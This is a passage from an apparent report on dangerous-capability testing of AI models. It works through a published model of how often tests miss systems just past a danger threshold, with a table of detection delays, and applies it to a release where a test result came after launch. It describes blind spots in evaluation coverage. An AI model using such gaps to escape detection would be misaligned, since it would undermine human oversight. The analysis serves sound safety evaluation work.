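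The base rate is probably also rising. If models keep improving while the trigger stays the same, a growing share of the models that reach it will be dangerous, and base rates estimated from earlier years will be too low. As the table shows, the range in which testing has the lowest expected loss will shrink as this share grows, until someone raises the trigger.

### How late a test can be

A single recall figure is also a simplification, because a test is more likely to detect a model far above the threshold than one just above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale, y, from mild to severe. An AI system has a true level on this scale, and testers estimate it as the highest level that any of their tests detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

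How far they fall short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which may differ from one part of the scale to another. If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, and y* is the threshold, the chance that the tests miss a system at level y above it is

e^(−k × (y − y*)).

With k = 2, a system one unit above the threshold goes undetected 14% of the time. With k = 0.5, it goes undetected 61% of the time, and recall reaches 90% only when the system is 4.6 units above the threshold. Recall is worst for the first systems to cross the threshold, the ones an early warning is supposed to catch.

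Bova and colleagues illustrate the delay with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5, and systems that advance by one unit per time step. The next table gives their results and the values of k that their figures imply. In the last two rows, testers have hardly any tests for dangers above level 6.

| k up to level 6 | k above level 6 | Average delay (steps) | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
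| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 40% |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out the cases in which the testers never notice the crossing. If the threshold were moved up into the neglected part of the scale, they would miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however good their tests for milder dangers were. Putting all the effort into severe dangers is also risky, because the testers then have little idea how close systems are to the threshold, and they notice the crossing about one step later than if they spread their tests evenly.

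The model implies that tests should be spread over the levels just below and just above the threshold, which is difficult when systems improve quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI published its result on 1 December, after OpenAI had released both Astra models. OpenAI had issued its precautionary rating in August.

Bova and colleagues' numbers are only illustrations, and it may not be possible to put all dangers on one scale. *The Price of Intelligence* leaves open whether even general capability is one dimension or several. Bova and colleagues' model also has no false alarms, because its tests never detect a danger that isn't there. Safeguarding every new AI model would therefore always score best on its measures, with no delay and no misses. Comparing testing with that rule would require adding a penalty for safeguarding harmless AI models, and Bova and colleagues suggest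 allowing for false positives as an extension.
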